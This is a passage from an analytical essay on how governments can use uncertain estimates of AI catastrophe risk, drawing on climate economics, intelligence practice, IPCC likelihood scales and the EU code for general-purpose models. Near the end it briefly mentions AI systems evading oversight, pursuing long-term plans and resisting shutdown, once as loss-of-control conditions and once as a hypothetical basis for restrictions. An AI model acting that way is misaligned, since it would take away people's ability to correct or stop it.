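If the measure removes only 2% of the risk, it at best breaks even, whichever forecaster in the range is right. The analysts might therefore propose a $1 billion trial, with a commitment to expand it if it works and cancel it if it doesn't. Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend adaptive strategies like this for long-term problems in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which ensures that emissions fall but limits the cost of reducing them.

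Keeping options open has drawbacks. If the full measure would work and the annual risk is really 5%, a one-year trial at a tenth of the scale saves $9 billion but gives up $45 billion of expected protection. The analysis takes time and skilled people, and someone has to watch for the result that should trigger a change and have the power to act on it. A policy that officials could formally revise may be permanent in practice once an industry depends on it.

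A common criticism is that analysts still rely on judgement when they choose the scenarios. Suppose the measure removes a tenth of the risk, and the analysts test it at annual risks spaced evenly between 0.1% and 5%. It pays off in 82% of their runs. If they space the risks by equal ratios instead, so that there are as many runs between 0.1% and 0.2% as between 1% and 2%, it pays off in only 41%. Anyone who reports either percentage as a measure of robustness is therefore relying on an unstated prior.

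The method is meant to find where a policy fails rather than to count how often it does, and the measure fails below 1% however the analysts space their runs. But the analysts still have to decide how far each input can vary, which causes the model includes, and what counts as doing tolerably well. For AI catastrophe, they also lack a trusted model, and they can't test a policy against a route to disaster that nobody has imagined. The method is better suited to comparing safeguards against known kinds of attack than to finding a policy that is safe in every possible future.

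### Small probabilities of enormous losses

Break-even analysis works poorly when the loss is so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any cost. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that climate change might be such a case, because extreme outcomes could dominate a cost-benefit analysis even if they were very unlikely.

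His argument starts with the common assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. If C is consumption as a share of today's level, economists often put the value of an extra dollar at

C^(−η)

where η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. The value has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.

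Whether this causes trouble depends on how quickly the probability of such losses falls as their size increases. The probability of an extreme outcome falls exponentially or faster in a thin-tailed distribution, and more slowly in a fat-tailed one. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares two distributions for global warming that give nearly the same probability of warming of at least 4.5°C.

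| Warming of at least | Thin-tailed | Fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

At 20°C, the probabilities differ by a factor of almost 400. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which distribution is right.

Weitzman argued that fat-tailed distributions tend to result from our ignorance. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide it is. An analyst has to average over many possible widths, and the widest curves add a lot of probability to the extremes. The result is a fat-tailed distribution called Student's t. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them thin, because extreme events are too rare for analysts to learn their frequency from the data.

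If the value of a dollar grows faster than the probability shrinks as outcomes get worse, the expected benefit of reducing the risk is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it would mean giving up nearly all consumption to reduce the risk slightly, which he didn't recommend. He made the benefit finite by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, based on the value society places on its own survival.

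That value then largely determines the answer. Let λ be the value of survival in multiples of consumption, and p the probability of a catastrophe that ends civilization. With η at 2, Weitzman's formulas imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the risk is

λp / (1 + λp)

With λ at 1,000 and p at 0.5%, this is 83%. With λ at 100, roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, it is 33%. Only the product of λ and p matters, so a tenfold error in the value of civilization distorts the result as much as a tenfold error in the probability.

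William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs special conditions, which don't hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. Under the usual formula for the value of consumption, society should pay even if the chance of impact is 10 to the power of minus a million. That seems absurd, and people don't behave that way.

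Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he found that very large falls in output were too rare for the theorem to apply unless people were unusually averse to risk. This is useful evidence about wars and revolutions but weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because the affected countries could still trade with the rest of the world and get help from it.

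His most useful objection is that the theorem does not include policies. A disaster may be bad enough to dominate a calculation of expected welfare without affecting any choice, if no available policy would prevent it. Someone who cites the enormous harm of extinction as a reason to adopt a measure still has to show that the measure makes extinction less likely.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that a modeller can remove the infinity by capping the losses or cutting off the tail, but the result then depends on where the cap or cut-off is. He seems right, given the fall from 83% to 33%. Pindyck agreed that extreme outcomes are central to climate policy, but found that once losses are capped, a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

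Society also faces more than one possible catastrophe. Pindyck imagines twelve, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one, but society can't spend 120% of GDP. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) argues more generally that a society shouldn't necessarily avert every catastrophe whose prevention passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Weitzman's 2009 list of comparable dangers included asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems", so spending on AI safety has to compete with spending on the others.

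Counting all future generations makes the loss larger still. Shulman and Thornley object that this would require governments to reduce existential risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do now. Jones similarly finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even when he gives future generations no weight.

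When probabilities are extremely small, we may not know whether a measure helps or harms. Suppose the only argument for a measure is a one-in-a-billion chance that it prevents extinction. It might equally have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, for instance by giving a badly designed safety system control of something important. The two chances would then cancel out, however valuable survival is. This is a good reason to ignore a tiny probability that somebody made up, but not a tiny probability supported by evidence that one outcome is more likely than the other.

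### Treating an unknown risk as zero

Ignoring a risk because nobody can measure it is the opposite mistake. Weitzman complained that people treat small and imprecise probabilities as if they should be "set precisely to 0". An analyst who leaves a catastrophe out of a cost-benefit analysis also treats its probability as zero.

The $0.1 billion measure breaks even at an annual risk of one in 10,000, so a government that rejects it because the probability is too speculative acts as if the risk were lower than that. Uncertainty about the probability doesn't justify this, because it is no more a reason to assume a low value than a high one. The government might, however, have good grounds for believing the risk is that low, or it might doubt that the measure works.

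The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern later criticized Nordhaus, telling The Intercept that people can't act as if they know the probabilities of extreme climate events. This is a fair warning against false precision, but a government still has to accept or reject each measure.

### Waiting for better information

If an estimate is unreliable, it can make sense to wait for a better one, depending on which mistakes can be undone.

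Suppose the measure now requires a single payment of $100 billion for protection over the next ten years. As before, it removes a tenth of the risk of a $10 trillion loss. The annual risk is either 0.1% or 5%, and a study will show which in a year. The table shows the expected net benefit in billions of dollars, treating each year separately and ignoring interest.

| | Annual risk is 0.1% | Annual risk is 5% |
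|---|---|---|
| Buy now | −90 | +400 |
| Wait, then buy only if the risk is 5% | 0 | +350 |

If the two risks are equally likely, buying now is worth $155 billion on average and waiting is worth $175 billion. Buying now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is better because it avoids the chance of wasting money that can't be recovered. Buying now becomes the better choice only if there is more than a 64% chance that the risk is 5%.

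If the government could instead pay $10 billion a year and stop at any time, it should start now as long as that chance is above about 18%. It would lose only $9 billion if the study found a low risk. The threshold for the single payment is also about 18% if this year is the last chance to buy, because waiting would mean never having the protection. The same evidence can therefore justify acting or waiting, depending on whether the government can stop the spending and whether it could still act later.

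Climate policy has both problems. Pindyck points out that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours acting early, but money spent on insulation or more efficient cars cannot be recovered either, which favours waiting. Weitzman thought a "wait and see" policy would suit pollutants that clear quickly, but by his figures about 35% of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000. People might therefore learn that warming would be disastrous too late to prevent it.

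Some decisions about AI are also easier to reverse than others. A company can withdraw a dangerous system from its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Restrictions can also be hard to reverse if they drive researchers abroad or give a few companies a lasting advantage. A short delay before a release is easier to reverse than either, although it still does harm if the system would have saved lives.

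Waiting is also worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. The sceptics and worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project couldn't find a question due to be answered by 2030 whose answer they expected to close much of the gap between them. A government that waits for experts to agree on the probability of extinction may wait for decades. It could learn much sooner whether a safeguard stops people misusing an AI system, so a delay is easier to defend when the main doubt is about the measure and someone is already testing it.

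## Deciding which public decisions an estimate can justify

Even when a cost-benefit test favours a restriction, the people it burdens can reasonably ask where the probability came from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government can't answer them just by pointing to a forecaster. If it acts on the forecaster's probability, it has to explain that probability to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. By contrast, someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone an explanation, because nobody has to bet.

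Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal democracy, that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think the published probabilities of extinction from AI express such beliefs, since neither similar past cases nor a trusted theory supports them. They conclude that a government shouldn't use those probabilities to justify restricting anyone. For example, it might restrict the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Much of the burden would fall on the people and companies that benefit from such models, and they could fairly ask why they should accept it because of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics studying these forecasts or companies using them in private decisions.

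They also place the burden of proof on advocates of restrictions. Their essay gives several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. It leaves out the reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. A footnote explains that this is partly because they find those reasons less persuasive, but mainly because they think advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so have to defend those estimates against charges of bias.

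*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible. For example, sellers of synthetic DNA could screen orders better. Governments could reward people who report software flaws, and they could help hospitals, schools and power grids test their defences. These measures would reduce the damage from attacks whether or not the attackers used AI.

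The same essay calls a government measure "extraordinary", and harder to justify, if it restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm, places the burden on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. An emergency order against open models would do all three, while Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild.

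### Doubts about safety as well as danger

In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace replies that nobody can avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is guessing at the size of the benefits and harms, even if nobody writes the guess down. If it ignores the guesses of thousands of AI researchers, it will rely on the guesses of whoever makes the decision. But Grace doesn't think governments should act on the exact survey figures, and says urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response.

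In a comment beneath the essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Englander also argued that if policies should help even when the risk is negligible, someone should check that they also help when the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to Grace on coercion. Restricting people and leaving them alone may both rest on guesses, but a liberal state owes a special justification to the people it restricts. A criminal court similarly acquits a defendant when the evidence is too weak. But failing to justify a restriction doesn't show that AI is safe, just as an acquittal doesn't show that the defendant is innocent. Funding safety research restricts nobody, so a government deciding how much to spend on it also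 needs to consider why the risk might be underestimated.

The principle also protects people who never agreed to the risk. Governments make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and few people consider that illegitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a drug company can run a trial, whereas no company could prove that its AI will never contribute to extinction. That is a strong objection to requiring such a proof, but a weaker one to requiring tests for particular dangerous abilities.

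Englander's first objection seems right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, another essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that drastic interventions would make things much worse. It also says it describes what they see as the median outcome, without trying to quantify probabilities. But someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% also expects survival in the median case, so a forecast of the median can be accurate without addressing that risk.

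The May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives reasons for doubting that restrictions would work. It points out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. It also says that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and that a breakthrough in cheaper training could undo a policy of keeping dangerous abilities scarce. People can examine these reasons, which would count against an ineffective restriction even if the risk were high. But they don't establish that restrictions would increase the risk of extinction, and a few extra months could be valuable if defenders used them.

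Englander's second objection exposes a gap, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Suppose a DNA screening programme costs $1 billion a year and prevents $2 billion of ordinary harm, so it is worth having even if AI poses no danger. Suppose there is also a 5% annual risk of a $10 trillion disaster, and the programme removes a fiftieth of that risk. The programme is then worth another $10 billion a year, but expected losses of $490 billion a year remain. It passes both of Englander's tests and is still far too little. Helping at negligible risk is a good reason to adopt a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy is enough.

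### Three kinds of confidence

Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser on why a probability isn't enough for a decision. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) compares two analysts who each give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election, but on very different grounds. One has done a rigorous study and found an even race. The other hasn't looked into the election and has no reason to favour either candidate.

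Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. Evidence is reliable if the judgement depends more on facts about the case than on what the analyst already believed. In 2007, CIA Director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a Syrian nuclear reactor was certainly part of a weapons programme. But analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, so Hayden could offer this conclusion with only low confidence. Bush decided not to attack, because his policy required an imminent threat.

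The range of reasonable opinion mattered in the search for Osama bin Laden. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95%, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they disagreed, Morell explained that recent successes had made counterterrorism officials trust their methods, while the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser's article on the search, argues that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into one number. That is true for placing a bet, but a single number wouldn't have led Obama to ask why the estimates differed.

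Responsiveness to new information is how much an estimate would change with more time and effort, and it matters most for deciding when to act. Obama first heard about the compound in fall 2010 and asked for more investigation. By the following spring, officials had run out of practical ways to learn who lived there, and the occupants might leave at any time. This weakened the case for waiting, even though nobody had confirmed that bin Laden was there.

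In a standard expected-utility calculation, weak evidence for a probability doesn't by itself change what someone should do. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that weak evidence still matters ethically, because many people think a government shouldn't harm anyone without concrete justification. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that forecasts of extinction from AI rest on weak evidence and that opinions about the risk vary widely. But they also say that little evidence could change anyone's mind about the risk. If so, waiting for a better estimate would achieve little, which removes one of the usual reasons for delay.

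Officials seem able to use these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals hypothetical decisions, including a hostage rescue with a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were there. They also randomly varied the quality of the evidence, the amount of disagreement and the prospect of learning more. All three affected how the officials judged the decisions. An experiment with written scenarios can't show how much these factors would matter in a real crisis.

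### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, formally separates confidence from probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells report writers to first judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They may then use these judgments to derive a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which readers shouldn't interpret as a probability. A separate scale gives fixed meanings to words for likelihood.

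| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Report writers should normally give an event a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. When the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say so and give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. They shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean they don't know. For every important finding, they should write a "traceable account" of the evidence and explain how they reached their judgement. If one finding depends on another, such as flooding that follows from a certain amount of warming, they should grade the two separately.

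*Confident, likely, or both*, a 2020 study, notes criticism that writers applied the confidence and likelihood scales inconsistently in the IPCC's fifth assessment and that the distinction between the scales remained unclear. Some confusion is understandable, because a careful expert who has little confidence in a finding may also hesitate to call it likely.

### Grading one AI estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median probability of 2% for an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 is a useful test of both methods.

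| Measure | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of evidence | Low | There are no past cases, and the figure comes from judgement |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Wide | In 2022, superforecasters gave the same kind of event 0.73% and AI experts gave it 5% |
| Responsiveness to new information | Mixed | People will learn how fast AI is progressing, but perhaps not whether they can control much more capable systems |
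| IPCC evidence | Limited | Research on today's AI supports some of the steps to catastrophe, but not the whole sequence |
| IPCC agreement | Low | Months of discussion haven't brought the main groups together |
| IPCC likelihood | None | Confidence is too low to assign one |

The panel's conditional figures, 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, give a rough measure of how much learning the speed of progress would change an estimate. A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk at 2%. Learning the speed would raise that estimate by three percentage points a quarter of the time and lower it by one point otherwise, an average change of 1.5 points. That is large for an estimate of 2%, but people who disagree about the danger of rapid progress would still disagree as much as before.

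Under the IPCC's rules, a report could say that AI might cause a global catastrophe by 2050 (limited evidence, low agreement). A writer who didn't follow the rules and looked up 2% on the likelihood scale would call the catastrophe "very unlikely". That sounds reassuring, but the catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so a 2% chance amounts to at least 16 million expected deaths.

Leaving out the number also loses useful information. The grade "limited evidence, low agreement" could describe a dispute between 0.001% and 0.01% or one between 1% and 30%, and a government might reasonably act on only the second. The most useful report would give the grade, the range and the reasons for the disagreement, and present 2% as one panel's answer.

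A government also shouldn't read the 2% as the risk of doing nothing. The Institute asked the same panel how likely a major government was to restrict the release of an AI model, and experts who expect restrictions may already have included their effect in the 2%. If so, a government that cancelled its planned restrictions because the figure was low would remove something the forecast relied on.

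### What Europe asks companies to report

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their most powerful general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to help show that they comply, sets out what a company that signs it must do before selling a model.

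The company has to estimate both the probability and the severity of each risk. It can use a label such as "moderate", or a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies should also connect their model tests, scenarios of harm and resulting estimates.

Under the code, companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code doesn't set an acceptable probability of catastrophe. The criteria are usually tiers of model ability, and companies may add risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can already do. Companies must leave a safety margin for weak tests, safeguards that fail and abilities that improve after the assessment. They may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable.

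This avoids making a release depend on a doubtful probability, but deciding where to set a tier involves similar doubt. A company whose top tier is "helps a novice make a dangerous virus" needs some idea of how much harm would follow. The laboratory trial with novices showed that even experts can misjudge what a model with a good test score lets people do.

Samwald and colleagues ask for more openness about forecasts of AI progress than about forecasts of harm. When a company estimates when its models will reach the next tier, it must give its reasons, including "underlying assumptions and uncertainties". For risk estimates, it must justify them and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, but it doesn't have to show how the result would change under other assumptions. It does have to describe foreseeable conditions under which its case for going ahead would no longer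 hold, which is useful to know. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may be able to check an estimate that the public can't.

The code also requires the company to justify taking the risk, which reverses Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof. By their later criteria, this is still far from the most extraordinary intervention, because the duty comes from legislation rather than an emergency order, and a company can meet it by explaining itself instead of withdrawing its product.

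### How the international report treats disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that more than 100 experts contributed and that governments did not control the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The report aims to inform policy but recommends no specific measures, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (*International AI safety report 2026*).

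According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report says that some experts find loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to take seriously. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds that it might happen if AI systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down.

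Listing those conditions helps because researchers can test for them, and the wording avoids presenting a contested guess as a finding. But "vary widely" does little to help a government set priorities. Publishing the spread of estimates for a defined event, with separate grades for the evidence on each condition, would be more informative. The IPCC's method could be used for this without making the experts agree on a number.

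### Acting on what a company expects

The European code sometimes requires a company to act before a danger has appeared. If the company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, Samwald and colleagues want it to take measures before going ahead. Its decision may then rest on a forecast of progress rather than on anything it has observed.

If safeguards take months to build, a threshold that is triggered only by an observation could take effect too late. A company also doesn't need the public's agreement to restrain itself, so the objection about legitimacy hardly applies to a threshold it adopts voluntarily. But outsiders can't check the company's expectation unless they know what it forecast, by what date, and what result would prove the forecast wrong. They would need this information before a regulator imposed the same threshold on other companies.

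The benefit of acting early is hard to estimate too. Suppose a company delays training its next model by six weeks to improve security. Forecasters calculate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days, about 7% of the delay, because rival companies carry on.

The length of a pause can therefore be a poor measure of its benefit. But the three days would also be an estimate, so a reader would need to know what the forecasters assumed about the rivals and about any research the company continued during the pause. The pause could also do far more good than a three-day delay suggests if the company used the time to fix a serious flaw. A mandatory pause for every company would need a separate estimate, because rivals would have to pause too.

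### Matching estimates to decisions

The tables below give a judgement of what each form of estimate can support. "Yes" means the estimate can provide most of the case, "partly" means it needs substantial help from other evidence, and "no" means it is too weak or measures the wrong thing. The text after each verdict states what the publisher must disclose for that use.

| Form of estimate | Raising an issue | Ranking risks | Funding research |
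|---|---|---|---|
| Event frequencies | Yes: the period and what counts as a case | Yes: differences in how fully people report each harm | Yes: signs that past rates no longer apply |
| Multi-step calculation | Yes: every step and its probability | Partly: low and high totals, and missing routes | Yes: which uncertain steps research could settle |
| Survey | Yes: the exact question and who replied | Partly: whether the same people judged every risk by the same definition | Partly: the reasons for disagreement |
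| Tournament | Yes: each group's estimate, not just a combined one | Partly: whether some people rate every risk highly | Yes: which answers would change forecasters' minds |
| Misuse model | Yes: the attacks it covers and leaves out | Partly: the full range for each total | Yes: which links between test scores and harm lack data |

| Form of estimate | Comparing safeguards | Setting thresholds | Restricting development |
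|---|---|---|---|
| Event frequencies | Yes: results with and without each safeguard | Yes: how far the threshold lies beyond recorded cases | Partly: evidence that the restriction would prevent those events |
| Multi-step calculation | Partly: which steps each safeguard changes, and the evidence | Partly: the total with critics' values for the steps | No: the steps that rest only on judgement |
| Survey | No: which safeguards respondents had in mind | No: the response rate and the spread of answers | No: the policies respondents assumed |
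| Tournament | Partly: paired forecasts with and without each safeguard | Partly: forecasters' records on similar questions | No: each group's reasons and the remaining disagreement |
| Misuse model | Yes: trials of each safeguard's effect | Partly: the upper end of the range and how inputs are correlated | Partly: whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere |

Raising an issue needs the least support, because a mistake usually just wastes some attention. The 2023 survey showed that concern about extinction isn't confined to a few campaigners, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in saying that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply report combined answers.

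An estimate's fragility can even help funders decide which research to support. If the estimate changes tenfold depending on whether a safeguard works, and a $5 million trial could test the safeguard, the trial may be a good investment. There is less reason to fund another survey on the same question. The publisher therefore has to show which uncertainties research could reduce, as well as which are largest.

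Misuse models are better for comparing safeguards than for setting thresholds, because a threshold depends on the total risk. A regulator that uses the upper end of the range as a precaution should disclose how much stricter this makes the rule. Otherwise, companies can't tell whether a limit comes from evidence or from a safety margin.

Restrictions on development vary too much for one standard of evidence. To justify a law that delays a release until the company has tested for a specific dangerous ability, a government needs evidence that the ability matters, that the test can detect it and that the delay would help. A misuse model and a good trial might provide enough evidence. An indefinite ban on training more capable systems would affect many people who have done nothing wrong, so a government would need to explain why milder measures wouldn't work and what evidence would lead it to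 lift the ban. It should also show that the ban would do more good than harm across the range of reasonable probabilities, or openly defend the probability it chose.

No current survey or tournament estimate of extinction risk can justify such a ban by itself. The case would be much stronger if several AI systems resisted shutdown outside the laboratory and developers repeatedly failed to fix the problem. The government could then show people the records of the incidents and failed fixes as its reasons for a restriction, even if experts still disagreed about whether the chance of extinction was 2% or 20%.
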